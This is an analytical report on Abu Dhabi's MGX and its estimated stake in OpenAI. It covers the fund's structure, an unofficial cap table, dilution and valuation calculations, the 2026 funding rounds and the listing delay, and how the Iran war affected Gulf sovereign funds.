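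MGX has not named the fund's investors. In a statement Reddy quotes, it mentions only "major institutional and private investors" from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) repeats Bloomberg's report that regional sovereign wealth funds were among them. Some state funds in the region therefore have a share in the OpenAI holding, but nobody has said which ones or how much they committed.

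Who profits depends on how much of the money invested is MGX's own and how much is the fund's. If MGX buys $2 billion of OpenAI shares, half with its own money and half with the fund's, and the shares double in value, MGX's owners make $1 billion on their half. The other $1 billion of profit belongs to the fund's investors, minus any fees and share of the profit they owe MGX for managing their money. Reporting the full $2 billion as Abu Dhabi's gain would overstate it by almost $1 billion, unless Abu Dhabi institutions had also supplied most of the fund's money.

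### Which OpenAI shares are in the fund?

The public evidence doesn't show how MGX divided its OpenAI shares between itself and the fund. The fund is old enough to have taken part in every known purchase. *MGX Fund I LP*, its entry in the register of Abu Dhabi Global Market, the emirate's financial free zone, gives its founding date as 8 May 2024, five months before the first of those purchases.

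The fund may have been too small to hold everything at first, however. Ithildin's summary of the July 2025 filing lists the fund's gross assets as $1.43 billion, but MGX had announced a $2 billion investment in Binance that March, and Binance is now among the fund's listed holdings. If the figure is right, it may date from before the Binance purchase, or MGX may have made some investments itself and moved them into the fund later, as investment firms often do while a new fund is still raising money. MGX could have done the same with the early OpenAI shares.

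The March 2026 purchase is more likely to have included outside money from the start, because MGX's board had noted new commitments from international investors in February. This is only an inference from the timing.

MGX also has investment vehicles besides its main fund. Pipeline Road's *MGX Fund I LP Files Section 3(c)(7) Exemption Notice* (2026) reported that the main fund had claimed a US exemption for private funds in June, and its *MGX I Co-Investment 7 LP Files Section 3(c)(7) Notice* (2026) reported that a separate partnership had done the same in August. Such private funds accept only investors who meet a high wealth threshold and, unlike ordinary investment funds, don't have to publish their holdings.

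A co-investment partnership lets selected investors put extra money into a particular deal alongside the main fund. The number 7 suggests that MGX has set up several of these partnerships. Any of them could hold OpenAI shares, but their names don't show whether they do.

### Do other Middle Eastern funds hold shares?

No other fund from the region appears in the main published lists of buyers for the four deals. A fund's absence is weak evidence that it owns no shares, because most of the lists are incomplete and show only the investor whose name is on the purchase. Still, there is no public basis for describing Qatar's or Saudi Arabia's state fund, for example, as a direct OpenAI shareholder.

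| Investor | Named as a buyer in the four deals? | Known connection to OpenAI or to AI investing |
|---|---|---|
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | Yes | Also manages a fund that holds OpenAI |
| Mubadala, Abu Dhabi | No | Indirect interest as a founding partner of MGX |
| G42, Abu Dhabi | No | Indirect interest as a founding partner of MGX |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) | No | Possible investor in MGX Fund I, but not confirmed |
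| ADQ and L'imad, Abu Dhabi | No | Possible investors in MGX Fund I, but not confirmed |
| Qatar Investment Authority | No | Backed Anthropic and xAI |
| Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia | No | Possible investor in MGX Fund I, but not confirmed |
| Kuwait Investment Authority | No | Joined an AI infrastructure partnership with MGX |
| Oman Investment Authority | No | Backed xAI |
| Kingdom Holding, Saudi Arabia | No | Backed xAI |
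| Israeli institutions | No | Possible exposure through venture funds, but not confirmed |

The Abu Dhabi funds are the most likely to become direct holders, if they aren't already. Altman met several of them in January, but MGX was the only one OpenAI named in March. The others may have declined or preferred to invest through MGX. When OpenAI sought money from the UAE again in October, Stanciuc described the possible investor as a syndicate of UAE funds, with MGX leading the discussions.

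People often confuse investments in OpenAI's rivals with stakes in OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that the Qatar Investment Authority, the Oman Investment Authority and Kingdom Holding, Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal's investment company, invested in xAI in December 2024.

Investors in OpenAI's rivals can also hold OpenAI shares. OpenAI asked the investors in its October 2024 round not to fund five competitors, including xAI and Anthropic, according to newspaper reports cited by Arabian Business. MGX has nevertheless invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

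People also mistake infrastructure deals for stakes in OpenAI. The Kuwait Investment Authority joined the AI Infrastructure Partnership, which MGX founded with Microsoft and the American asset manager BlackRock to invest in data centres and related projects. OpenAI may pay to use a data centre, but investing in that data centre does not give an investor shares in OpenAI.

### Indirect exposure through other investors

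A fund can also invest in OpenAI through the American firms that bought its shares, without dealing with OpenAI or MGX. These firms manage money for clients, and large state funds and pension funds are typical clients. In 2025, Fortune reported that OpenAI made up roughly 10 percent of Dragoneer's funds after the $2.8 billion purchase. If a Gulf fund had $500 million spread evenly across those funds, about $50 million of it would have been in OpenAI. This example is hypothetical because venture firms rarely disclose their investors, but the same calculation applies to any Israeli insurer or pension fund that invests through them.

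Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala have stakes in SoftBank's first Vision Fund, but these don't give them a share of most of SoftBank's OpenAI investments. The two were the largest outside investors in that fund, which began investing in technology companies in 2017. SoftBank has invested in OpenAI mainly through a second Vision Fund, which relies on SoftBank's own money.

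Any investor can get some exposure to OpenAI by buying listed shares in SoftBank, Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia. Funds that hold a broad range of American shares almost certainly own some of these companies already. OpenAI is only part of each company's value, so a rise in its valuation would affect these shares much less than OpenAI's own.

Wealthy families in the Gulf or Israel may also hold shares. The March round raised more than $3 billion from individual investors through banks, and OpenAI didn't say where those investors live.

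## How large are the stakes, and what are they worth?

MGX probably owns between 0.5 and 2 percent of OpenAI, which would be worth roughly $4 billion to $17 billion at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. We estimated the stake from the sizes of the deals because neither company has published it. The only percentage available comes from an unofficial table that appeared in April 2026, and the published accounts of that table mention no other investor from the region.

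### The table that circulated in April 2026

Days after OpenAI closed its record funding round, a spreadsheet of its shareholders began to spread online. An investor named Sheel Mohnot posted it on X, according to MEXC's *OpenAI’s Cap Table Is Out* (2026), an article on a cryptocurrency exchange's website. The spreadsheet was labeled "estimated/reconstructed — not an official disclosure", as quoted in The VC Corner's *OpenAI’s Cap Table Just Leaked. Here’s What’s Actually Inside* (2026), though many headlines called it a leak. Outsiders made the estimates, apparently from public filings and data from secondary sales, according to MEXC, which doesn't name the people involved.

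The strongest endorsement came from Celebrity Net Worth, a website that estimates famous people's fortunes. It thought the document "looks authentic", according to Wallstreetcn's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure* (2026). That is weak support for the table, which isn't presented as an official record.

*The $852B Cap Table Mess* (2026), a web page built around the spreadsheet, lists MGX as holding 0.69 percent of OpenAI, at a cost of about $1.5 billion and a return of 3.9 times. At the $852 billion valuation, the stake would be worth $5.9 billion, a paper gain of $4.4 billion (calculated here).

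### Errors elsewhere in the table

Several other entries are inconsistent with what OpenAI and its investors have announced.

Wallstreetcn puts Amazon's stake at 4.66 percent, while *The $852B Cap Table Mess* puts it at 5.88 percent. Amazon would own 5.88 percent if it invested its full $50 billion, but $35 billion of that is conditional. By this report's calculation, the unconditional $15 billion would buy a little under 2 percent. The 4.66 percent figure matches neither the full investment nor the unconditional part.

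Nvidia can't have lost money on the shares it bought in the March round, because that round set the price the table uses. Those shares account for almost all of the $30.1 billion Nvidia spent, yet the table also shows it with a small loss, on a stake valued at $29.6 billion.

The largest problem in the table is the stake it lists for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The Foundation held about 26 percent in October 2025, and the table gives it 25.8 percent after the March round. But selling $122 billion of new shares at a total valuation of $852 billion should have reduced existing holders' percentages by about a seventh, leaving the Foundation with about 22 percent. Unless it received extra shares, the table overstates its stake by around $30 billion (calculated here). Because the percentages must add up to 100, an error that large would distort other entries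 too.

### What dilution did to a 2024 investment

When MGX invested in OpenAI in October 2024, the company was valued at $157 billion, so a $1.5 billion investment would have bought 0.96 percent of it.

The 2025 round then added $40 billion in new money at a valuation of $300 billion. New investors received 40/300 of the company, or 13.3 percent, so existing investors' percentages shrank by that proportion. MGX's 0.96 percent became 0.83 percent. Wamda's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX joins $6.6 billion OpenAI share sale* (2025) notes that the employee share sale in October 2025 brought in no new capital, so it did not dilute existing stakes. In March 2026, new investors received 122/852 of the company, or 14.3 percent, which reduced MGX's stake to 0.71 percent.

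That stake would have been worth $6.0 billion, or 4.0 times its cost:

852/157 × (1 − 40/300) × (1 − 122/852) = 4.0

Without the two dilution terms, the answer would be 5.4. Comparing only OpenAI's 2024 and 2026 valuations therefore overstates an early investor's return by about a third, because part of the increase is money that later investors put in.

The same method gives the return on each of MGX's known purchases. The calculation is simpler for a purchase in 2025, because only the March round dilutes the holding. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) puts the pre-money valuation for that round at $730 billion, and the return is this figure divided by the valuation at the time of purchase.

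| Purchase | Valuation at the time | Value of each $1 in March 2026 (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 round | $157 billion | $4.0 |
| 2025 round | $300 billion | $2.4 |
| Employee share sale, October 2025 | $500 billion | $1.5 |
| March 2026 round | $852 billion | $1.0 |

### Does the table count only the 2024 purchase?

The table's return of 3.9 times is close to the 4.0 times that a purchase in October 2024 would have earned. If half of the $1.5 billion had been invested in 2024 and half in the 2025 round, the shares would be worth $4.8 billion, or only 3.2 times their cost (calculated here). *The $852B Cap Table Mess* also labels MGX's investment "2024". So the table probably leaves out most or all of what MGX bought later, including its purchase in the March round.

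They had a practical reason to do so, since the table is built from public information and the amounts of MGX's later purchases aren't public. The table does count SoftBank's later investments, which were public. Wallstreetcn breaks SoftBank's cost down into about $0.5 billion in 2024, $30 billion in the 2025 round and $34 billion in the latest one. Applying the returns above to those sums gives $109 billion, about a tenth more than the table's $99.3 billion. So the compilers' result can differ from this calculation by billions of dollars even where they had good information.

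The table's figure for MGX, 0.69 percent, would be too low if it leaves out later purchases, but it may also overstate the first one. If MGX had put $1.5 billion into the October 2024 round, it would have invested more than the lead investor, Thrive Capital, which is possible but unusual. If the compilers made both errors, they would partly cancel out, and the figure could still be close to correct.

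The match between 3.9 and 4.0 suggests how the compilers got from a cost of $1.5 billion to a value of $5.9 billion, but it is not evidence that MGX spent $1.5 billion.

### What the calculation leaves out

Employee share grants also dilute investors between rounds. Share pay came to about $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, based on the difference between OpenAI's operating losses with and without it. That is about 0.3 percent of the company's $852 billion valuation, so a year of grants at that pace would dilute other holders by roughly 1 percent (calculated here). Over the year and a half between MGX's first purchase and the March round, this could explain part of the difference between 4.0 and 3.9.

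The change in OpenAI's corporate structure could matter much more. Until October 2025, investors held rights to a share of profits, up to a limit, in a company controlled by its nonprofit. OpenAI then became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and removed the limit. The investors' rights became shares, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the company.

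The calculation assumes that the earlier valuations already allowed for the Foundation's stake. If OpenAI had instead created that whole stake on top of the investors' holdings, their percentages would have fallen by about a quarter, and each dollar invested in 2024 would be worth $3.0 instead of $4.0. This is an extreme case, and the table evidently isn't based on it. But the terms on which MGX's rights became shares aren't public, so the return on its 2024 and 2025 investments is less certain than the formula suggests.

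Amazon's conditional $35 billion slightly changes other holders' percentages of OpenAI but not the value of their stakes. Until Amazon pays, OpenAI doesn't have to issue the shares, and a stake that would be 0.69 percent with those shares included is about 0.72 percent. But without the money the company is also worth $35 billion less, so the stake is worth the same.

### A low and a high estimate

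MGX's holding was worth at most about $56 billion in March, or 6.5 percent of OpenAI (calculated here). This assumes that MGX bought every share in its four known deals that can't be traced to another investor, and all the shares in the employee sale. The real figure must be far lower, since dozens of other investors also took part.

More realistic estimates require assumptions about MGX's share of each deal. In the low case, MGX was an average investor:

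- **October 2024:** MGX took an equal share of the $4.9 billion that didn't come from Thrive or SoftBank. With at least seven investors sharing that amount, this gives about $0.7 billion.
- **The 2025 round:** The only useful guide is the part that Dragoneer led, which raised $8.3 billion according to Smith (2025), in *OpenAI’s latest funding round was so popular early investors were reportedly miffed*. Investors other than Dragoneer put in about $0.5 billion each on average, and the low case assumes that MGX paid the same.
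- **October 2025:** MGX bought nothing, since only unnamed sources have placed it among the buyers.
- **March 2026:** MGX took an equal share of the $9 billion or so left for smaller institutions, or about $0.4 billion.

The high case assumes that MGX was among the largest investors in each deal, matching Thrive's $1.25 billion in 2024 and Dragoneer's $2.8 billion in 2025. It also assumes that MGX then bought $2.6 billion of employee shares, twice what it would have bought if the five reported buyers had split the sale equally. For March, it assumes that the five smaller co-leads supplied all of the remaining $9 billion and that MGX paid a fifth of that, or $1.8 billion.

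| Purchase | Low: cost | Low: value in March 2026 | High: cost | High: value in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 round | $0.7 billion | $2.8 billion | $1.25 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 2025 round | $0.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Employee share sale, October 2025 | None | None | $2.6 billion | $3.8 billion |
| March 2026 round | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
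| Total | $1.6 billion | $4.4 billion | $8.5 billion | $17.4 billion |
| Share of OpenAI | | 0.5% | | 2.0% |

The figures in this table are this report's calculations, not disclosed holdings. The paper gain would be about $3 billion in the low case and $9 billion in the high case. Some of it would belong to the outside investors in MGX Fund I. The unofficial table's $5.9 billion is near the bottom of the range.

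MGX's holding is larger in the high case, but its average return is lower, at 2.1 times cost against 2.8 times in the low case. This is because most of the money in the high case went in after 2024, when the shares were more expensive. Applying the table's 3.9 times to a larger estimate of MGX's spending would therefore overstate the value of its stake. An $8.5 billion investment would appear to be worth $33 billion, almost twice the high estimate.

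The low case is probably too low. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's 2nd board meeting of 2025* described the purchase in the 2025 round as "major", but the low case's $0.5 billion would be small compared with MGX's target of about $10 billion of deals a year. The low case also assumes that MGX bought no employee shares, which is very cautious.

The high case, on the other hand, would have used more than half of a normal year's budget in 2025. MGX could have afforded that, but it was also buying into Binance, Databricks and the chip company Altera that year. As another rough check, even if MGX Fund I had already invested its full $49 billion, it would have put an average of only $3.5 billion into each of its 14 companies. An OpenAI investment of $8.5 billion would be more than twice that, although some of it may be outside the fund. A total cost in the middle, perhaps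 $3 billion to $6 billion, seems most likely.

The two purchases missing from the public record could raise these figures. If MGX made them privately between late 2024 and early 2026, each extra $1 billion invested would have been worth $1.5 billion to $4 billion by March, depending on the price it paid.

All these values use the March price. The autumn round valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, excluding the new money (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*), and at that valuation the same shares would be worth almost 50 percent more. MGX may also have bought more shares in that round, but Bloomberg's sources didn't name the investors when the first $11 billion arrived on 6 November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). If UAE funds supplied the full $10 billion they had discussed in October, they would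 together receive about 0.8 percent of OpenAI (calculated here). That is more than MGX's holding in the low case, but the new shares would not yet have risen in value.

### Why better figures may not come soon

MGX's board reviewed its 2025 financial statements in February. These would resolve much of the uncertainty about its OpenAI stake, but the public summary in Sharjah 24 gives no value for the shares. MGX does sometimes disclose figures for individual investments. In November, after Anthropic's shares had begun trading on the stock market, a spokesperson put MGX's unrealised gain on Anthropic at about $20 billion. Varghese, who reported that number in an overview of MGX's investments, gives no equivalent for OpenAI.

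The draft listing documents that OpenAI filed in June 2026 are confidential, and even the public version may not show how much MGX owns. American rules require a company to name shareholders who own more than 5 percent of a class of its voting shares, along with its directors and top executives. A holding of 0.5 to 2 percent would normally fall below that threshold.

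## Did the revenue growth raise the value of the stakes?

The revenue growth raised the value of the stakes, but by much less than revenue itself grew. OpenAI's revenue run rate more than doubled between the first quarter of 2026 and November, while its share price rose by about 47 percent (calculated here). At the November price, MGX's estimated stake of 0.5 to 2 percent would be worth roughly $6.25 billion to $25 billion. That is $2 billion to $8 billion more than in March, not counting any shares MGX bought in the autumn. The August revenue report had no direct effect on the share price, which changed only when OpenAI sold new shares in the autumn.

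### How revenue turns into a price

Investors often value a fast-growing company by multiplying its yearly revenue, or its run rate, by a number they consider reasonable, called the revenue multiple. A company with a run rate of $10 million and a multiple of 20 is worth $200 million. If its run rate doubles, it is worth $400 million at the same multiple, but still only $200 million if the multiple falls to 10. Investors pay a high multiple when they expect fast growth and good profits later. They pay a lower one when growth slows, costs rise or shares in similar companies get cheaper.

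Because OpenAI's shares don't trade daily, news about its revenue can affect their price only at the next funding round or secondary sale. Funds re-estimate the value of their private holdings between deals, so MGX may have raised its estimate after August, but it hasn't published one.

OpenAI's multiple depends heavily on which revenue figure goes into the calculation.

| Valuation | Revenue figure | Multiple (calculated here) |
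|---|---|---|
| $852 billion, March round | $22.8 billion, first-quarter revenue annualised | 37 |
| $852 billion, August share purchase | $40 billion, August run rate | 21 |
| $1.25 trillion, autumn round | $50 billion, September run rate | 25 |
| $1.25 trillion, autumn round | $70 billion, September run rate with partners' gross sales | 18 |
| $1.25 trillion, autumn round | $105 billion, OpenAI's forecast for 2027 | 12 |

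The autumn multiple of 18 makes the price look cheaper than it was because the revenue behind it includes partners' gross sales. The March multiple of 37 excludes those sales, so the comparable autumn multiple is 25.

At March's multiple, a run rate of $50 billion would have given OpenAI a valuation of almost $1.9 trillion. The fall in the multiple from 37 to 25 cancelled about 60 percent of the gain that revenue growth alone would have brought (calculated here). The March price already included a lot of expected growth, some of which came over the summer, so the lower multiple doesn't necessarily mean that investors had lost confidence.

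The autumn price also depended on expected growth. OpenAI has told investors it expects revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. If OpenAI meets that forecast and investors then value it at 12 times its 2027 revenue, its shares will be worth about what they were in November 2026.

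### An old price in August

The $7 billion purchase of employee shares was the only deal made public around the time of Bloomberg's revenue report. It valued OpenAI at $852 billion, the same as in March, although the revenue run rate had risen about 75 percent since the first quarter and doubled since the end of 2025.

The growth may still have raised the value of the shares. OpenAI was the only buyer, so no outsider could offer more. According to 金融界, it had been preparing the purchase since the March round closed, so it may have reused the March price.

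The employees had reasons to sell even at an old price. Javier Avalos, chief executive of the private-market data firm Caplight, said many of them had fully owned their shares for some time, which puts pressure on a company to let them cash in. At the November price, the same shares would have sold for about $10.3 billion instead of $7 billion (calculated here).

MGX couldn't have used this deal to sell, because OpenAI bought only from current and former employees.

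### From $1.5 trillion to $1.25 trillion

The autumn round was the first real test of whether investors would pay a higher price. Accounts differ on who started it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Nears $30 Billion Funding Round* (2026), which relies on CNBC, reports that investors approached OpenAI with proposals in September and that the company presented the deal as an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock-market listing. The Financial Times reports that OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion and didn't find enough demand.

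The starting price is also uncertain. OpenAI first sought up to $30 billion at a valuation of as much as $1.5 trillion, according to *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方* (2026), a short item on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost. On 29 September, Bloomberg put the valuation at about $1.4 trillion before the new money. The higher number may have been an early target that OpenAI had dropped by the time the talks became public.

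By 5 October, UAE funds including MGX were discussing a combined investment of up to $10 billion. BlackRock, the University of California's endowment, Thrive and Andreessen Horowitz were also in talks. Stanciuc points out that OpenAI was presenting its $1.4 trillion valuation as a fixed price and had not chosen a lead investor to negotiate it, so the figure was still an asking price.

Three days later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's run rate was almost $50 billion, not $70 billion. Shares in companies that supply AI developers fell sharply that day. Nvidia lost 3 percent, Oracle almost 6 percent and the data-centre company CoreWeave almost 8 percent, according to RYT9's report of 9 October. But Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026) reported that US technology futures rebounded the next morning.

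On 22 October, CNBC reported that the valuation under discussion was $1.25 trillion, 11 percent less than OpenAI had been asking at the start of the month. UAE investors and Coatue, an American investment firm that already held OpenAI shares, were now leading the round. OpenAI asked investors that day to sign by the end of the following week.

The revenue news does not explain the size of the price cut well. A valuation of $1.4 trillion is 20 times $70 billion. If investors had believed the $70 billion figure and then applied the same multiple to $50 billion, they would have offered $1 trillion. The actual cut was only 11 percent, which suggests that many of them already knew how OpenAI had arrived at the two figures. This is plausible because the lower one came from documents OpenAI had given its backers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.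 Falling share prices elsewhere and doubts about OpenAI's spending could explain the cut just as well.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026) reported on 31 October that the fundraising target had also fallen, to $20 billion, and that OpenAI would raise less than that at the first close, when the first group of investors completes its purchase. OpenAI might then offer shares to wealthy individuals to make up the difference. Investors wired the $11 billion on 6 November, according to Bloomberg's sources.

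### Is $1.25 trillion the value before or after the new money?

OpenAI's pre-money valuation was about $1.25 trillion, according to the people CNBC spoke to. The first $11 billion of new investment brought the post-money valuation to about $1.26 trillion, and the full $20 billion would bring it to $1.27 trillion (calculated here).

The best confirmation of the price comes from OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar. She said publicly on 6 November that the round was still open and valued the company at almost 50% above the March figure, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). Both $1.25 trillion and $1.27 trillion fit that description, so her remark supports the approximate size of the valuation but doesn't settle whether it includes the new money.

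The pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion is the right figure for MGX's older shares because it leaves out any new shares and so covers nearly the same shares as the March valuation of $852 billion, which included those issued in that round. The increase from March is 47 percent. Employee share grants and the August purchase have changed the number of shares only slightly since then.

### Was there a second close?

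The revenue growth had probably not raised the value of the stakes by early December, although one report suggests otherwise. On 12 November, a post on X claimed, citing CNBC, that OpenAI had raised $15 billion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) repeated the post without adding evidence. Almost three weeks later, the Financial Times still put the total secured at about $11 billion and reported that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit.

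The Financial Times figure is more reliable because it is later and draws on six people familiar with the fundraising. Both figures could be right if the $15 billion included money that investors had promised but not yet paid. Either way, OpenAI was short of its reduced target.

### Who was in the Emirati group, and what did it pay?

Published reports name only one member, MGX, though RYT9 and others refer to several "funds" from the UAE.

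MGX seems to have taken part in the first close. Emarat Al Youm's *«أوبن.إيه.آي» تنجز صفقة تمويل بـ 11 مليار دولار* (2026), an Emirati newspaper's version of an item from the UAE's state news agency, names MGX and SoftBank as participants. MGX has not announced the deal itself, and there is some evidence against its participation. Varghese's overview of MGX's investments on 23 November mentioned no OpenAI purchase after March, and on 1 December the Financial Times listed MGX only among the "expected participants" in the round. The state agency's item is still the most direct evidence. The overview could easily have missed an unannounced deal, and the Financial Times list seems to cover the whole round, including the part OpenAI had yet to raise.

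The amount the Emirati group paid is much less certain. On 6 November, TMTPost reported that the group would be the largest investor and would commit billions of dollars, while SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing investments of hundreds of millions. If those two firms paid less than $1 billion each, more than $9 billion of the first $11 billion came from the Emirati group and other investors. The group's payment could therefore have been from about $2 billion to nearly $10 billion.

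In October, the group was considering investing up to $10 billion in a $30 billion round. If it kept that one-third share, it would invest about $3.7 billion in the first close, or $6.7 billion in total if the round reached a full $20 billion. These amounts are illustrations, not reported figures. An investment of $3.7 billion would buy about 0.3 percent of OpenAI (calculated here), which MGX would share with the other funds in the group.

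### Did revenue or Gulf money support the price?

Revenue growth gave investors a good reason to pay a higher price. Even at a $1.25 trillion valuation, they paid a third less for each dollar of OpenAI's annualised revenue than in March. The company also told the Financial Times that it had nearly 100 million paying customers, compared with 55 million paying subscribers at the end of March, though the two counts may not cover the same people. According to the state agency, SoftBank also took part, so the Emirati group was not alone in accepting the price.

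But few investors wanted to buy large amounts at that price. OpenAI cut its valuation by 11 percent and its target by a third, and by 1 December it had raised only a little more than half of the lower target. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy clients had shown interest in the round, and described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. Ehsan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* that OpenAI got its money "but not on the terms it wanted".

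The full $20 billion would have been only 1.6 percent of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If investors in general had found that price attractive, OpenAI should have been able to sell that much without extending its deadline.

Investors resisted partly because of events outside OpenAI. The company had settled on a valuation of $1.25 trillion by 22 October. At about that time, the Nasdaq had its worst day in months amid worries about AI spending and rising oil prices, according to International Business Times. Anthropic's stock-market listing later that month, at $1.5 trillion instead of the $2 trillion first expected, made OpenAI's price harder to defend. In late November, OpenAI was still asking investors to accept the valuation it had set before that listing. OpenAI's own finances also put them off. The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026) reports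 that investors worried most about the company's valuation, then about its ability to keep raising cash.

Both explanations can be true. Revenue growth probably accounts for most of the rise in valuation above $852 billion, because investors had little other reason to pay more for a company whose losses were growing. Emirati money probably helped OpenAI keep the valuation at $1.25 trillion when demand was weak. Without the Emirati group, OpenAI would have had to accept a smaller first close or look for other investors, perhaps at a lower price. It is impossible to tell how much lower without knowing what the group paid.

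As an existing shareholder, MGX also stood to gain on paper from a higher valuation, unlike a new investor. If its stake is 0.5 to 2 percent, it is worth $1.25 billion to $5 billion more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion than at $1 trillion. This is a weak reason to overpay, because MGX has to buy the new shares with real money and can't spend a paper gain on the old ones. No published evidence shows that this potential gain influenced MGX's decision. Still, a price that depends partly on existing shareholders is less convincing than one set by new investors, and SoftBank and Coatue were existing shareholders too.

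Investors in late private rounds sometimes negotiate special protection, such as extra shares if the company later lists at a lower price. Their shares are worth more than older ones without the same rights, so multiplying the new price by all the shares overstates the company's value. The reports on the autumn round don't describe the rights attached to the new shares, so MGX's older holding might be worth somewhat less than the headline valuation implies.

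### Why did OpenAI delay its listing?

OpenAI cited its focus on AI safety when it postponed its listing until at least 2027. Reports from August suggest that the valuation also mattered. According to 金融界, the company's advisers said it could wait until 2027 for better markets and stronger results, or list in 2026 at a lower valuation. Altman reportedly called any option below $1 trillion unworkable.

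The bankers warned that individual investors might have little interest in OpenAI's shares, given how far shares in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had recently fallen after its listing.

OpenAI was therefore already leaning towards a 2027 listing for financial reasons about two months before the safety explanation appeared. Safety may have influenced the final decision but is unlikely to fully explain it. The autumn round gave OpenAI a valuation above Altman's minimum without the risk of a public sale. By December, the company was planning to list in the first half of 2027, according to the Financial Times.

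### What the delay means for holders who want to sell

Until OpenAI goes public, an investor the size of MGX has few ways to turn its shares into cash. It could look for a private buyer, but OpenAI restricts such sales. OpenAI and Anthropic have been acting against unauthorised sales, including sales through special purpose vehicles.

The size of MGX's stake is another obstacle to selling it. Even OpenAI's $7 billion purchase in August was only slightly larger than the low estimate of the stake's value at the November price, and the high estimate is more than three times the low one. In the autumn round, OpenAI struggled to sell $20 billion of new shares even though the money would go towards the company's growth. An existing shareholder trying to sell several billion dollars' worth at the same time would probably have to accept a lower price.

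A listing would not bring immediate cash either. Existing shareholders usually have to agree not to sell for about six months afterwards, so that heavy selling doesn't push the price down. If OpenAI lists in the second quarter of 2027 on those terms, MGX could not start selling on the market until the fourth quarter.

Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI may have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood towards AI improves. At a valuation of $1 trillion, shares from the autumn round would be worth about 20 percent less than their buyers paid, while shares from the March round would still be up by about 17 percent (calculated here). Earlier purchases by MGX, the Emirati group, would remain far more profitable, so a weak listing would hurt the group's newest investment most.

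Waiting could hurt MGX even if the valuation holds. The first $11 billion is less than OpenAI's operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter alone, although part of that loss is pay in shares, which uses no cash. If the listing is delayed again, OpenAI may need another private funding round first. MGX would then have to invest more or accept a smaller percentage of the company.

A state fund can usually wait, since it doesn't need the money on a particular date. But MGX Fund I also manages money for pension funds and other institutions, which will eventually want cash back. Deutscher notes that the money OpenAI raised in the autumn should help it pay for its infrastructure until it lists. All of that money went to OpenAI, so these investors got no cash from it.

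## What have the war and AI building at home cost the Gulf funds?

The war with Iran has cost Gulf governments oil and gas income, but it hasn't stopped their funds from investing. In October, the research firm Global SWF expected Gulf funds to invest $136 billion in 2026, their second-highest yearly total on record, according to Martin's *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (2026). For Abu Dhabi, building AI infrastructure at home may be the larger expense. The first phase of its biggest data-centre project is priced at $30 billion, more than the high estimate of what MGX's OpenAI shares were worth in November. Public accounts don't show how the partners will split the cost.

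### The war and the Strait of Hormuz

The war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and it blocked most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. A ceasefire started on 8 April, but Iran soon resumed its blockade and the United States began its own against Iran. An agreement on 17 June lifted both blockades. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships, and in October the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, attacked Saudi Arabia with drones and missiles. The conflict was still going on in early December.

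Before the war, 20 to 21 million barrels of oil a day passed through the strait, about one-fifth of world supply, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). ПРАЙМ reported that the world was short of 1.8 million barrels a day in August, more than double earlier forecasts. It also cited an International Energy Agency estimate that 2026 could bring the largest yearly shortage in five years.

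Shortages raise prices, so an exporter that could still ship most of its oil did not necessarily lose money. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, rose from about $73 a barrel when the war began to about $95 in late November, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Gulf’s Guns-and-Butter Problem Could Ripple Across the Globe*. At the later price, a country could sell 23 percent less oil and earn as much as before (calculated here).

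The war has therefore affected the Gulf states differently depending on their geography. In April, the IMF (2026) noted that Oman's sea access lies entirely outside the strait and that higher oil prices could improve its public finances. Saudi Arabia can send oil by pipeline to the Red Sea, and the UAE can send some of its oil to Fujairah, on its east coast. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar have no such outlet. The IMF's April growth forecasts, as Zawya, EnterpriseAM and The National (2026) reported them, follow the same pattern.

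| Country | Can it load tankers outside the strait? | IMF growth forecast for 2026, made in April |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | Yes | Above 3% |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes, on the Red Sea | 3.1% |
| UAE | Yes, at Fujairah | Above 3% |
| Bahrain | No | -0.5% |
| Kuwait | No | Below zero |
| Qatar | No | -8.6% |

Qatar's forecast is much worse than Kuwait's or Bahrain's because the attacks also extensively damaged its infrastructure. All these figures were probably too optimistic. The IMF assumed trade and energy production would return to normal by the middle of 2026, but the fighting resumed in July. The Houthi attacks in the autumn also made Saudi Arabia's Red Sea route less secure.

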